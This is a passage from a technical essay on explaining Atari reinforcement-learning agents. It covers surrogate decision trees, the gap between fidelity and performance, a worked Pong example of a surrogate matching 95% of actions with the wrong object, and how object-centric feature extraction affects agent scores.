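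Qian and Zhao measure fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. A logistic regression matched the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man 82.9% of the time but played much worse than the agent. A decision tree matched the deep Q-learning agent in Road Runner only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than the agent. They conclude that fidelity and performance are separate. The tree's low fidelity still makes it hard to defend as an explanation of the agent.

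The trees are also hard to interpret. For example, one path chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that their features have no explicit meaning and propose using vision-language models to find better ones. They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out a tree's action in four situations, but people can do this by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what the features represent.

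### Matching 95% of actions with the wrong object

Meaningful features and high fidelity would still not be enough. Suppose a Pong policy moves up when the opponent's paddle is above height 42 and down otherwise. A surrogate uses the same rule with the ball instead of the paddle. As before, the ball's height has a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 20, and the paddle's distance from the ball has a standard deviation of 3. If both are normally distributed, the two rules disagree in a share of frames equal to

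$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{3}{20} \approx 0.047$$

The surrogate therefore matches about 95% of the policy's actions, and a reader would conclude that the agent follows the ball.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Policy | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 60 | 62 | Up | Up |
| Ordinary play, close to the threshold | 41 | 43 | Up | Down |
| Paddle frozen at 62, high ball | 60 | 62 | Up | Up |
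| Paddle frozen at 62, low ball | 20 | 62 | Up | Down |

With the paddle frozen, the policy always moves up, while the surrogate moves up only when the ball is above 42, which is half of the cases. Their agreement falls from 95% to 50%, no better than chance.

A tree that received exact heights for both objects would learn the right rule, because the paddle's height predicts every action. But if the segmenter misses the paddle, or measures its height with a typical error of more than about 3 pixels, the ball's height becomes the better predictor and a tree with a single threshold will split on that instead.

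A useful measure of a surrogate's fidelity therefore has to include changed inputs. One freezes or moves each object in turn, runs both the surrogate and the original policy, and reports how often they agree for each change. A readable policy trained from scratch doesn't need this check because its rule produces the action, though the features it uses may still need checking.

### What the extraction costs

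Extracted features can improve performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, hiding the maze raised the score from 3,174 to 5,880 with object masks and to 7,188 with planes. Any loss depends on how much detail the features keep. Blüml and colleagues also trained agents on a list of each object's position and other properties, the form closest to the variables of a causal model. These agents did as well as the image-based ones in Pong and Boxing, but scored 49 instead of 290 in Breakout and 3,934 instead of 7,849 in River Raid. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the loss of spatial detail. The list also covered only two frames instead of four, which may have contributed.

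Extractor errors can cause policy errors. In Amidar, replacing the enemies' pictures with pigs hardly affected the score of agents using binary masks (520 before, 531 after), but the score of agents using a separate plane for each object category fell from 526 to 108, possibly because the extractor treats pigs as a different category and puts them on a different plane. In iTRACE's labelled examples for Skiing, one labelled the actual skier as decoration and another labelled a stray segment as the skier. The final code still worked, but the paper lists iTRACE's dependence on good segmentation as a limitation.

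When information is removed before training, its absence is harder to notice because the agent may find a substitute. In River Raid, a jet flies along a river and must avoid the banks. OCCAM hides the banks, yet its agents scored about as well as agents that received the full image. But when the researchers straightened the river, the score fell from 7,939 to 2,904 with object masks and from 7,849 to 6,689 with ordinary frames. Blüml and colleagues explain that agents can learn the river's course by playing. The masked agents presumably used the visible objects to work out where they were along the river. Someone reading an explanation based on those objects might then conclude that the jet turned left because of a ship, when the ship only marked a bend in the river.
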